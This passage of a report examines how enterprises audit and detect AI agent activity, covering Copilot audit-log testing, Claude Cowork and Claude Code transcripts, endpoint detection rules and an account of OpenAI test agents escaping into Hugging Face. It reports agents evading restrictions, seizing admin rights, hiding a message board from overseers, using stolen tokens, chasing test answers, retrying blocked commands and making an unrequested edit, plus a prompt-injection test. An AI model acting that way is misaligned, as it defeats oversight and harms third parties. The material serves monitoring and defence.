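Korman and Knowles both found their gaps by deliberately doing something that should have been logged and then checking the log. A security team can do this routinely. It sets up a test account and a few harmless files, has Copilot or another agent read one of them, and notes the time. A day later, someone checks whether the entry is in the vendor's log and shows the right user, agent, file and action, then looks for it in the SIEM. If the entry is in the vendor's log but not in the SIEM, the fault is in collection, which the company can usually fix itself. If it is in neither, the company has to report the problem to the vendor.

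Copilot logged most file access correctly, so a team that tested with the same simple request every month might never have found the gap. Tests should vary the wording of the request, the application and the type of file. A reply to the forum post about Copilot Studio advises testing each administrative action separately and writing down the event names that appear, which would also catch a mislabeled event.

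Suppose a company tests 20 actions a month and each takes ten minutes to carry out, look up and write down. This comes to a little over three hours of work a month. The company also needs a licensed test user, because Copilot Studio records audit events only for users with a Microsoft 365 license. But monthly tests are weak against faults that come and go. If an event fails to appear 5% of the time, independently on each occasion, the probability that a year of monthly tests will catch at least one failure is

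1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46,

and with weekly tests it is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93.

Weekly tests by hand would take about fourteen hours a month. Scripts can do much of the work, but someone has to repair them when the vendor changes its interface or event names. Scripts also have to allow for slow logs, since one that checks after 30 minutes will raise false alarms about entries that arrive the next morning. Following up on a failed test may take the most work. Knowles' team exchanged messages with Microsoft for six months and repeatedly supplied new test data, and two events were still unreliable at the end.

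Testing with planned actions covers only what the team thought to try. Comparing two records of the same real activity can reveal gaps that nobody anticipated, as it did for Clermont. The easiest comparison is between the number of Copilot entries in Microsoft's log and in the SIEM for the same day, which would expose a missing subscription at once. It would not have exposed Korman's gap, because the entries were there and only the reference to the file was missing.

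To detect file access missing from the audit log, a team needs a record from outside the log. Office 365 IT Pros identifies two candidates: the compliance records that Microsoft stores in each user's mailbox, and a programming interface that returns the history of a user's conversations with Copilot. If the history shows Copilot summarizing a document and the audit entry lists no file, something is wrong. It is less clear how independent these records are of the audit log. The mailbox record now lists the files that Copilot consulted, but this seems to be a recent change. If one component of Copilot supplies the list for both the mailbox record and the audit log, a fault there would leave the file out of both, and comparing them would show no difference.

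This comparison also reduces employees' privacy, because the conversation records contain what they typed. A company can limit the intrusion by comparing only test accounts, or by having software report mismatches without showing the text to anyone. Keeping more complete records also carries a legal risk. The law firm Redgrave, cited by Office 365 IT Pros, warns that once a record shows that Copilot opened certain files for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if Copilot only accessed them briefly during a search. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft charges for each audit record of their use and collects these records only after the customer turns on the paid feature.

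Neither control can restore entries that the service failed to write before the first test. They also can't help where the vendor records nothing, and Microsoft says it doesn't log some of the channels through which people use Copilot Studio agents. A log can pass every test and still not distinguish an employee from an agent in her browser.

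## Claude Cowork and Claude Code: agent records outside the company's audit log

Testing a log doesn't help when the vendor hasn't connected the agent to it, as was the case with Claude Cowork throughout the first half of 2026. Cowork is a desktop agent from Anthropic. It reads and edits files in folders that an employee connects to it, and it reaches services such as Google Drive and Slack through MCP connectors.

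Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, in a copy archived on 27 March 2026, says that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which customers' security and compliance staff use to retrieve records. The history stayed on the employee's computer, where administrators could not manage or export it. Anthropic advised customers who needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated work. But Cowork was on by default and could only be turned on or off for the whole organization, so a company that wanted to exclude only its finance team had to ask Anthropic for help. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* says the university turned Cowork off for everyone, and that the most critical concern was the missing audit record.

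In April, Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced that Cowork was generally available and that companies could enable it for chosen groups, but the Compliance API did not yet include its sessions. On 21 May, Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) listed chats, uploaded files and projects as the content customers could retrieve. Cowork sessions on employees' computers became available through the API on 11 August, about four months after general availability.

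Anthropic was already receiving the data before it offered transcripts. Claude runs on remote servers, so the laptop had to send each prompt and tool result there, and the transcripts come from those same requests. They omit sessions that ended before Anthropic began capturing transcripts for a given customer, so after an incident in February the laptop may hold the only full record.

### OpenTelemetry export

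Until August, the main central record was an export through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending telemetry from software to a collector the customer runs. Cowork sends an event when the employee submits a prompt, Claude replies, a model request succeeds or fails, or a tool finishes. Another event records whether the employee approved or rejected a tool call, or had settings that allowed it automatically.

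All events that follow from one prompt share an identifier, "prompt.id". In the earlier sales summary example, a search for that identifier would return the twelve file reads and the Slack message together, which would not be possible with the separate application logs.

An administrator has to enter the collector's address, the protocol and any authentication headers in the organization's settings. By default, the employee's computer sends the events, so it must be able to reach the collector. Anthropic's servers send the events from cloud sessions, so for those the collector must be open to the public internet at an encrypted address. Anthropic notes that the settings page will save an address that doesn't meet these requirements, but cloud sessions will then send nothing to it. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, needs its own configuration because, according to Anthropic, the Cowork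 form doesn't affect it, even when an employee uses it inside the same desktop app.

According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions of Cowork send only metadata unless the company deploys a policy called "otlpContentCapture" to each device. The metadata includes the employee's email address, the folders she connected, and whether each tool call succeeded and how long it took. Cowork sends prompts, replies, file paths and connector names only with the policy. Without it, a security team could learn that an agent used a connector at 10:04 but not which service it reached or which file it changed.

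Sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app, and scheduled tasks in the cloud, send only metadata regardless of the policy. Some older desktop versions send content even when no policy is set, so a company may be collecting employees' prompts without having decided to.

Anthropic said in March that this export did not replace audit logging for compliance purposes. Its current help page, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, repeats this, and neither version gives a reason. The reason may be that, for local sessions, the record depends on the software version, policy and network connection of the laptop on which the agent is working. An auditor would presumably want a record that doesn't vary from one employee's machine to the next.

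### What a session transcript contains

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud became available through the Compliance API in beta on 3 August 2026. Transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on employees' computers were added in beta on 11 August, and both sets left beta on 26 August. Transcripts of sessions in Claude's Chrome extension followed on 18 September and are still in beta.

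Each session comes with a verified user ID and email address, an organization ID and timestamps, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The more informative records are for scheduled tasks in the cloud, which list an agent as the session's owner and the person who started the run in a separate field, an arrangement that resembles delegation. The record of a session on an employee's laptop names only the employee, but it also identifies the product, so an investigator at least knows that the employee was using Cowork.

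The transcript contains the prompts, the replies, and the tool calls with their inputs and results. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, it omits the model's reasoning, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tool definitions, and all images and PDFs. It includes web search queries but not their results. Tool inputs and results are cut off at 10,000 bytes unless the person retrieving them asks for more, up to about one megabyte.

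A Claude Code transcript could mislead an investigator about who gave an instruction. Project instruction files, which Claude Code reads for standing guidance, and skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, both appear in the transcript as ordinary text from the user. If an instruction to delete old records appears under the user's role, the investigator should check whether the employee typed it or it came from a file that a colleague wrote.

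A transcript also records the agent's conversation, rather than changes on the computer. If the agent runs a script that changes forty files, the transcript contains the command and whatever text the script returned. In the sample transcript in Anthropic's documentation, the agent reads a test file and then replies that it has updated the test, but there is no tool call for the edit. The sample is probably abbreviated, but in a real case the agent's reply would be weak evidence of the edit. The investigator would need the tool call, its result and preferably the changed file.

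Microsoft and Google, by contrast, record at least some of their assistants' file access in the customer's audit log, as the earlier examples showed. Salesforce has a beta feature for exporting session traces from Agentforce, its platform for building agents. According to Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*, a customer requests a session by its ID and receives a trace in OpenTelemetry format, which most monitoring tools accept. This saves the customer from converting the data, but someone must already know which session to request.

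### Sessions without a transcript

Anthropic captures local sessions only while the employee is signed in with her company's Claude Enterprise account. If she uses Cowork under a personal account, the company gets no transcript. Companies on the cheaper Team plan get no transcripts either, so they still depend on the OpenTelemetry export.

Several other kinds of session are missing, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*:

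- Claude Code sessions that use an API key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers
- Claude Code sessions through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, including scheduled ones
- sessions under an agreement that Anthropic retains no data

Organizations with Anthropic's settings for HIPAA get local transcripts only for Cowork and Claude Code, and only for 30 days.

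Personal accounts are probably the hardest of these gaps to close, because the company has no administrative rights over an employee's personal Claude account. When developers use Claude Code through Bedrock, the company at least has an account with the provider and can configure Claude Code's telemetry on company machines. If an agent running under a personal account edits a company file, the connected application's log may be the only central record of the edit.

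The session list does not indicate what it leaves out. If investigators request a session that Anthropic did not retain, they get the same "not found" error as for a session that never existed. A missing transcript is therefore poor evidence that the employee made a change by hand.

### Matching a transcript to the application's log

Investigators need to distinguish three records. Anthropic's activity feed lists events in the customer's Claude account, such as sign-ins, new chats, file uploads and changes to settings, but never includes what anyone wrote. The sample entry in Anthropic's *Compliance API* has the user's email address, network address and browser. The transcript contains the conversation and the tool calls. The connected application's log, which Google or Slack keeps, records what reached the application.

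The feed covers six years and shows new events within a minute, so it is the easiest to mistake for a full record. Since 24 September 2026, it has left out file names, even in older entries. An alarm that searched the feed for sensitive file names would have stopped working that day. Anthropic also offers an older way to download audit logs, but it covers only the past 180 days and leaves out chat titles and contents.

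Suppose an employee asks Cowork on her laptop to correct one figure in a shared budget spreadsheet, and the agent edits the file through a connector. A week later, a colleague complains that another figure is wrong. The application's log records the time of the edit, the employee's account and the file's ID.

The investigator first has to find the session. The list of local sessions can be filtered by time but not by user, so she asks for sessions that began before 15:20:19 and were last active after about 15:15, then picks out those with the employee's email address. She needs the few minutes' margin because the last-activity time comes from the last request to Claude. If the employee closed the app right after the edit, that request may have come before the edit.

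She then retrieves the transcript and looks for a tool call to the connector. In Cowork and Claude Code, the call's name includes the connector and tool names, and its input should contain the file's ID. Anthropic gives all messages from one request to the model the same timestamp, so the transcript has no separate time for the edit. If the tool call is stamped 15:20:05 and its result 15:20:31, the edit should fall between those times, as the entry at 15:20:19 does.

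| What to match | In the transcript | In the application's log | When the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | User ID, with the email address from the session list | Account that made the edit | The connector uses a shared account |
| Time | Stamps on the tool call and its result | Time of the edit | Several edits fall between the two stamps |
| File | ID or path in the tool's input | File ID | The input has only a file name, or is cut short |
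| Action | Tool name, input and result | Type of event | The agent used a script or a browser instead of the connector |

Time is often the weakest of these. An agent can make several tool calls at once, all with the same timestamp, and the interval grows if it has to wait for the employee's approval. She might also have had the spreadsheet open and changed a cell herself in those 26 seconds. The transcript gives each tool call an ID that would show whether she or the agent made the change, but an ordinary application log has no field for it. The OpenTelemetry export can narrow the interval because it sends an event when each tool finishes and includes how long the tool ran. Anthropic says that these events and the Compliance API share user and organization IDs, so the investigator can combine them by person and time.

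Shared accounts cause a different failure by obscuring who asked the agent to act. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, acts in channels through service accounts that the customer sets up, according to *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security. The guide calls the connected service's log the authoritative trail of what the agent did, but an investigator needs the transcript to learn who asked for it, and the transcript's field for that person can be empty.

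The match can also fail when the agent doesn't use the connector. If the agent edits a copy of the spreadsheet in a folder that syncs with Drive, the sync program uploads the new version later. Drive's log would probably list the sync program as the application, and the transcript would contain the file's path on the laptop instead of its Drive file ID.

A successful match shows that the agent made the edit during the employee's session, but not whether she wanted it. Her prompt may show that, and the approval event in the OpenTelemetry export may show whether she allowed that particular call. In this example, the prompt asked for one correction and the tool's input contains two, so the agent chose to make the second.

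### Sensitive text, storage and readers

Anthropic does not mask passwords, web addresses or personal data in transcripts, and it keeps local transcripts for six years unless the customer sets another period. If an agent reads a configuration file that contains an API key, the key goes into the transcript. Administrators can't yet delete a local session, so the practical remedy is to replace the key.

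A shorter retention period limits the exposure but also limits investigations. The shortest custom period is 30 days. *Visibility*, Anthropic's lesson for administrators, says the setting applies to the whole organization, so one regulated department can determine the period for everyone. With a 30-day period, a company that discovers a harmful edit after two months has no transcript to consult. Shortening the period later prevents customers from retrieving older local transcripts but doesn't immediately erase them, because Anthropic stores each message for the period that applied when it captured the message.

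Cloud sessions have no default retention period, but an employee can delete one, and the company then can't recover its transcript. A security team that relies on these transcripts therefore has to copy them regularly. The Compliance API provides transcripts only on request, so a team that fetches them every night may wait up to a day before it can search them, while OpenTelemetry events arrive as the agent works. Each fetch of local sessions should also overlap with the last by a few minutes. Anthropic warns that otherwise the company's copy can permanently miss a session whose final request was still being processed.

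Storage itself is cheap. Suppose 2,000 employees each run five sessions per working day and an average transcript takes up 200 kilobytes. That makes 10,000 transcripts and 2 gigabytes a day, or about 500 gigabytes over 250 working days. Anthropic allows 600 requests a minute, so fetching a day's transcripts takes at least

10,000 ÷ 600 ≈ 17 minutes.

Reading one day's transcripts at two minutes each would take 333 hours, a full workday for more than forty people. In practice, software has to search them, and people read only the few that it flags or that an investigation needs. The lesson for administrators says that a record nobody reviews is not a control, and it recommends sending the data to the company's existing review process.

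Following that advice can expose the transcripts to many people. Only the organization's primary owner can turn on the Compliance API, and only owners can create the keys for reading content. But a key that gives access to local sessions does so for everyone in the organizations it covers. Once the text is in a SIEM, every analyst with access to that data may be able to search it. Many companies will also give a key to an outside vendor. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of security products that take in this data, several of which analyze the conversations.

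A more restrained arrangement would copy only the session list into the SIEM, with its names, times and products, and leave the transcripts with Anthropic until someone opens a case. A second person could approve each retrieval, and the company could log who read what. This would slow urgent investigations somewhat, and software could no longer search the text for problems that nobody has reported. But the company could more easily comply with European limits on reading what employees write.

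## Coding and browser agents as endpoint monitoring sees them

Endpoint monitoring shows activity on the computer itself better than a session transcript does, and it works even when the employee uses a personal account. But it records almost nothing about why the activity happened.

### A coding agent's process tree

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why a test fails. The agent starts a shell (the program that runs typed commands), and the shell starts git, a package installer or the test itself. Because the operating system tracks which process started which, endpoint monitoring can reconstruct the session as a tree, with the terminal at the top, followed by Claude Code, the shell and the tools. Every process in the tree runs under the developer's account.

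On another day she might type the same commands herself. The two sets of records would compare roughly as follows.

| Field | Developer types the commands | Agent runs the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer's | The developer's |
| Programs | git, npm, curl, python | The same |
| Parent processes | Terminal or editor, then a shell | The agent's program above the shell |
| Startup options | None that concern an agent | May show that approval prompts were off |
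| Connections | Whatever the commands contact | The same, plus the model's service |
| Timing | Pauses to read and type | Often several commands within seconds |
| Request behind the command | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Parent processes are the most useful difference, but they can mislead in both directions. In an AI code editor such as Cursor, commands that the developer typed in the built-in terminal can appear under the editor's name. An agent's work can also be recorded without a link to the agent. Elastic, which also sells endpoint monitoring, describes a change on a Mac to Claude Code's memory file, where the agent keeps notes between sessions. The record named "cat", an ordinary command for handling text. The agent had probably updated its own notes through a shell, but the file event alone didn't show that.

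An agent's startup options can show whether anyone was approving its commands. Coding agents normally ask before they run a command or edit a file, and Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* alerts when an agent starts with those prompts switched off. The alert shows that the developer gave up a check, which many do for speed, but not that anything went wrong.

### Two readings of one Mac

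On 23 July 2026, two separate searches led Elastic's analysts to that Mac. Approval prompts were off, and shells running under Claude Code had logged in to a web application at a temporary public address and downloaded spending figures. The same session opened a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background jobs to keep it open after a restart.

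This could have been a developer setting up remote access to her own dashboard with an agent's help, or an intruder doing much the same thing. Elastic documents both readings and doesn't choose between them. The endpoint software had recorded and flagged suspicious activity on the machine for three days, since 20 July, but even a detailed reconstruction afterwards didn't establish whether the activity was legitimate.

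The developer's request would probably have settled the matter, but companies could not yet retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions on laptops. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) says that traditional endpoint and network controls can't capture the prompt or the tool call. CrowdStrike had a reason to point out the gap, since it was announcing a product that collects both, but it also sells traditional endpoint monitoring, so the admission is somewhat credible.

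If a coding agent runs in a vendor's cloud, as GitHub's cloud agent does, the laptop doesn't even record a process tree, and may record little more than a later download of the finished code. Virtual machines on the laptop cause a similar problem. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ran an agent inside Windows' built-in Linux environment, and Windows recorded neither its processes nor its connections. A company that allows such environments needs monitoring inside them too.

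### Browser agents

A browser agent leaves fewer traces, because the browser is already running and the employee has already signed in. If the agent is an extension or part of the browser, it can read a page, fill in a form and press a button without starting a shell. Endpoint monitoring records the browser's process and its connections, which would be there anyway. Neither a click by the agent nor a click by the employee produces a separate process event.

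The connection to the model's vendor doesn't help much either, because it might come from an agent working through the company's expense system or from an employee asking a chatbot for a recipe. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that looks for connections to model services but ignores those from browsers, because reporting them would flood the results. They leave browser use to web proxies, which can show that an AI service was in use but not necessarily what an agent did on another site.

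Browser agents are easier to find when a separate program starts its own browser with options that let software control it, because monitoring can record both the new process and the options. In a case from the security company Sophos, Claude Code used a browser-automation add-on, and the records showed the chain of programs from a shell to the add-on to PowerShell, Windows' scripting tool.

A list of installed extensions is a reasonable start for monitoring agents inside the employee's own browser. Akamai, which sells controls for such extensions, cites research by LayerX, a browser-security company it has acquired, that nearly 75% of AI browser extensions request high or critical permissions. Permissions show only what an extension could access, so to learn what an agent did, the security team still needs the application's audit log, the vendor's transcript, or a website to which the agent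 identifies itself.

### Ordinary work that triggers intrusion alarms

Coding agents, by contrast, leave plenty of records, and some of those records resemble an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of data from Windows computers in June 2026. Of the AI-agent hits on rules that block an action, 56.2% concerned access to credentials and 28.8% concerned running programs. Sophos counted affected machines rather than individual events and does not give the number of machines, so the percentages show which kinds of rule agents trigger but not how often.

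The most common credential alarm fires when a program decrypts passwords or other login data saved by a browser, which intruders do to steal accounts. The browser-automation add-on did this too, almost certainly to work in the user's existing browser session, but Sophos still thinks the alarm was justified.

In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official site, python.org. It used a built-in Windows tool that intruders also use for downloads, and Sophos' software blocked it. The agent changed the command slightly and tried again a second later. It tried several more variations over ten minutes, then switched to a different built-in tool, which the software also blocked. The file was legitimate, so the blocks only delayed the developer's work. They also produced a series of alarms for one harmless task, and because the agent changed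 its method after each failure, the series looked more like the work of a determined intruder.

Canale and Soulis explain why better rules about behavior may not solve this. Let β(p) stand for what a program p does (the processes it starts, the number and timing of its connections) and ι(p) for the names involved, such as the product and the remote service. Two programs a and b are "behavioral twins" if

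β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

A detector f that uses only β must then give f(a) = f(b), so if a is an agent and b is an ordinary script, it either flags both or misses both.

The test used one Windows laptop, 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which closely matched the agents. One rule flagged any script runtime, such as Python, that had an encrypted connection and had started a shell. A broader rule applied the same conditions to every program.

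| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script runtimes only | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Any program | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of flagged workloads that were agents. Both simple rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation, and missed an agent that controlled a browser without using a shell. Agent Detector did better because it also checks whether the program connects to a known model service.

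Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the program's perfect score makes it look better than it is. They had corrected the software after seeing its errors on some of the same tests, and it found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. When they scanned at random moments while an agent worked intermittently, only 15 of 40 scans found it. Many model services also share network addresses with unrelated sites. The program can identify a connection to one of these services only for a few minutes after the computer has looked up the service's name, but it normally scans once an hour.

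*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts might spot AI systems acting outside human control, quotes a software engineer who calls it "futile" to separate agents from people by technical traces, because both increasingly use the same devices and interfaces. The engineer would apply the same monitoring to both. The claim of futility seems too pessimistic for coding agents on a managed laptop, where the program's name and the model's address are often available, but it is closer to the truth for browser agents. Even a perfect detector would show only that an agent was running, while the security team usually needs to know whether a particular action was acceptable.

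### Rules for outcomes under an AI parent

Elastic Security Labs takes a position between these two. In an article prompted by the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, it recommends alerts for outcomes that matter regardless of who caused them. These include a program collecting credentials, a connection to an unusual destination, and persistence (installing something that restarts by itself). An AI tool among the parent processes adds context and can raise an alert's priority, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the alert.

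Elastic has published one of these rules, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, in full. It runs every five minutes and searches the last nine minutes of file events. It raises a high-severity alert if a process with a name such as "claude", "cursor" or "codex" successfully opens, creates or changes a file on a list that includes browser password stores, cloud credentials and the shell's startup files. Analysts following the investigation guide check whether the company has authorized the tool and whether it opened several sensitive folders in a row, a sign that it was collecting credentials.

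A team should test for the rule's limits. On Linux it covers only file creation, so it cannot detect an agent reading an existing file. Its description mentions SSH keys, which developers use to sign in to servers, but version 8 of the file list has no entry for the private keys. The rule also checks the name of the process that touched the file, but in the July case that process was often a shell or helper rather than Claude Code.

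Parent-process rules cover some of that gap. In February, Elastic (2026) added a rule that raises any existing endpoint alert to critical severity if the process behind it, or that process's direct parent, is an AI coding tool. Another rule records the child processes of AI tools, including routine commands such as "git status". It also fires when Claude Code reads its own access token from the keychain, the Mac's password store, although this behavior is documented. Elastic treats this second rule as background for an investigation rather than as an alarm, which is sensible for other teams too.

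Some assumptions behind these rules already look dated. Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* calls it unusual for an AI tool to compile code on its own. Coding agents that check their work by building the program do this routinely, so on many developers' laptops the rule's alerts would mostly show that an agent is in use.

Elastic argues firmly that security teams should not ignore everything that runs under Claude Code just because it is an approved, signed program. The vendor's signature shows who made the agent, but a model generates the commands, possibly after misinterpreting the task or processing hostile instructions in a web page. In one case that Elastic reviewed, endpoint software blocked an agent in Cursor that tried to extract decrypted passwords and tokens from a Mac's keychain. If the company had excluded everything under Cursor from monitoring, the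 attempt would presumably have succeeded without an alert.

### Secrets exposed during routine coding

Outcome rules work best when the secret is in a file that someone thought to list. On 22 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables and exposed working passwords. According to the headline, the exposure covered ten sessions and included tokens for HR systems.

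The story rests at least partly on the assistant's own "confession", and an agent's account of its actions can be wrong. It also appears to come from NordLayer, which sells AI Scout, a product for monitoring employees' use of AI. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) had covered AI Scout in October. The mechanism is plausible, but a single case from a vendor doesn't show how common the problem is.

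Endpoint monitoring would have recorded only part of such an incident. If the assistant opened a configuration file, there could be a file event with the file's name. A program can read environment variables without opening a file, and Elastic has a separate rule for the collection of secrets from them. Even if that rule fired, the record would not show whether the assistant had included a password in its next message to the model, because that message leaves the laptop encrypted.

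According to a second November report, InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in Claude Code's local settings files in public code repositories, and another 1,160 in older versions of repositories, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts. Claude Code writes to the local file when a developer tells it to stop asking for approval of something. Endpoint records would show an approved program saving its settings and, perhaps days later, a developer publishing her code. Searching the repositories for secrets is a better control here than adding another endpoint alarm.

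### The number of alarms

Even a very accurate rule can produce too many alarms, because agents run so many commands. Suppose a company has 2,000 developers, their agents run 300 commands each per day, and a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless commands. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. The number of false alarms is

2,000 × 300 × 0.001 = 600 per day.

If an analyst needs 30 minutes for each alert, 600 alerts take 300 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 38 people. Elastic says its security team used AI agents to cut the time per alert from 30 minutes to under three. At three minutes each, the same alerts would still take about four people a full day.

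Real incidents would be hard to find among them. If six of the day's 600,000 commands were harmful and the rule caught every one, the chance that a given alarm was real would be

6 ÷ (6 + 600) ≈ 1%.

To have only ten false alarms a day, the rule could be wrong about only one command in 60,000. Grouping alarms helps because those from one task tend to arrive together. For example, Codex's repeated attempts to download Python would become one case instead of several.

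Exclusions are the other remedy. In a tuning note for its rules on AI tools, Elastic (2026) reports that excluding one file name reduced noise from the sensitive-files rule by 74%, and excluding certain internet domains reduced another rule's noise by 34%. Excluding two commands that display network settings reduced noise from a rule for the agent OpenClaw by 99%. A 74% reduction in the example above would leave 156 false alarms a day.

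These results also weaken the case for trusting whole tools, because they suggest that a few harmless behaviors cause much of the noise. The first exclusion applies to "Local State", a file that browsers and many other Windows applications keep, but only in certain folders. Chrome keeps its copy elsewhere, so the detection rule still covers it. Every exclusion still creates a blind spot. A team should record what each one covers and retest it when an agent changes, because a folder that was harmless may later hold credentials.

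Sophos reaches a similar conclusion from its own data. It has already adjusted one rule, more than five years old, that agents were triggering by how they format PowerShell commands. It would leave other rules alone, such as those covering decrypting browser passwords or adding programs to the startup folder, because the activity is risky whoever begins it. This means some legitimate work will stop until somebody approves it.

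When Canale and Soulis' program finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice that they have to acknowledge, which is a milder response than blocking the agent. The notice returns at every scan, up to once an hour, while the agent is still there. Notices this frequent would be tolerable only if the finding were correct. Each scan takes about 154 milliseconds, which adds up to less than ten seconds of processor time a day.

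### Linking commands to the model's instructions

Researchers have also tried to recover the reason for an agent's actions, which endpoint monitoring misses. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records an agent's conversation with its model and its actions on the computer at the same time. The system uses eBPF, a way to run small, checked programs inside the core of an operating system. One set of these programs copies messages where the encryption software handles them as plain text. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections.

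The system then matches the two streams in three ways. It traces the processes that descend from the agent, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and checks whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the action. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown with Claude Code on a Linux server, running each task three times with the system and three times without it.

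| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average delay is 2.9%, which would make two hours of agent work take about three and a half minutes longer. Most developers would probably accept that, although companies often run several monitoring programs at once and the delays add up.

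There is much less evidence on detection. In one test, the agent was supposed to download and build a program, but a web page contained a hidden instruction to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly judged that the agent's actions didn't fit its goal. The test shows that the method can work, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which would require many harmless sessions. At 600,000 commands a day, that rate largely determines whether a company could use the system.

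The system also intrudes on privacy more than ordinary endpoint monitoring does. It collects the full text of the developer's conversation with the agent, including any password or customer record in it, and passes it to another model for analysis. A company could restrict the system to servers and test machines, or keep the text on the laptop until an outcome rule fires. Either choice would reduce the intrusion but leave some sessions without an explanation.

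*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks agents without using the conversation. It addresses a different gap. When an agent writes a script and an unrelated process runs it later, the process tree no longer leads back to the agent. Agent-Warden therefore marks the agent's processes, every file they write, and every process that reads such a file. In a controlled test, it reconstructed one such chain that the agent software's own trace had missed. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

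The marks spread easily. When a marked process ends, the system also marks the process that started it, whether or not any data passed between them. On a laptop where a developer and an agent edit the same project, her editor would pick up the mark as soon as it opened a file the agent had written, and the files she saved afterwards would pick it up too. A mark therefore shows that an agent may have influenced a file, but not that the agent made the last change.

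## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: when each security team found out

An alarm shortens the detection delay only if someone interprets it correctly. In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff saw several signs that agents in a test environment were getting around their restrictions, but did not realize until 20 July that the agents had left that environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for answers to the security test that OpenAI had set them.

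Unlike in office use, no employee had lent these agents a login. Inside OpenAI they used a service credential that many research jobs shared, and at Hugging Face they started with other people's access tokens, which they had found exposed on the internet. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. But as in office use, a log entry alone could not identify the agent responsible. An entry under the shared credential did not show which test run had made the request, and an entry under someone else's token identified the token's owner instead.

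### What OpenAI saw between May and July

OpenAI gave the dates in a technical report on 26 August. The agents were allowed to install software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network. From May they also used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet against the rules | An internal team noticed at around this time |
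| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network | On-call staff traced it to a security test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought Artifactory down | Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights, and rebuilt the server |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents were soon back on the internet | No alert until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents entered Hugging Face and widened their access | No alert until 19 July |
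| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert reported unusual activity involving Artifactory's identities | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and made the connection |

On 27 June the on-call staff correctly connected the scan to a particular evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The test was supposed to make agents look for security flaws, so the staff probably took a network scan as a sign that the test was working, and may have paid less attention to where the agents were scanning.

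The responders on 5 July also acted sensibly on what they knew. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new jobs. They reported the flaw to the server's developer the next day. But the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier and the internal team had seen an agent using it in late May, this information did not reach the people deciding whether to resume.

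According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the server cleared the message board as a side effect. The agents soon made another, and they were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. Activity on that scale is easy to find for someone who knows to look in the server's folders, but the leaders had been told about a compromised server and so had little reason to look for messages between agents.

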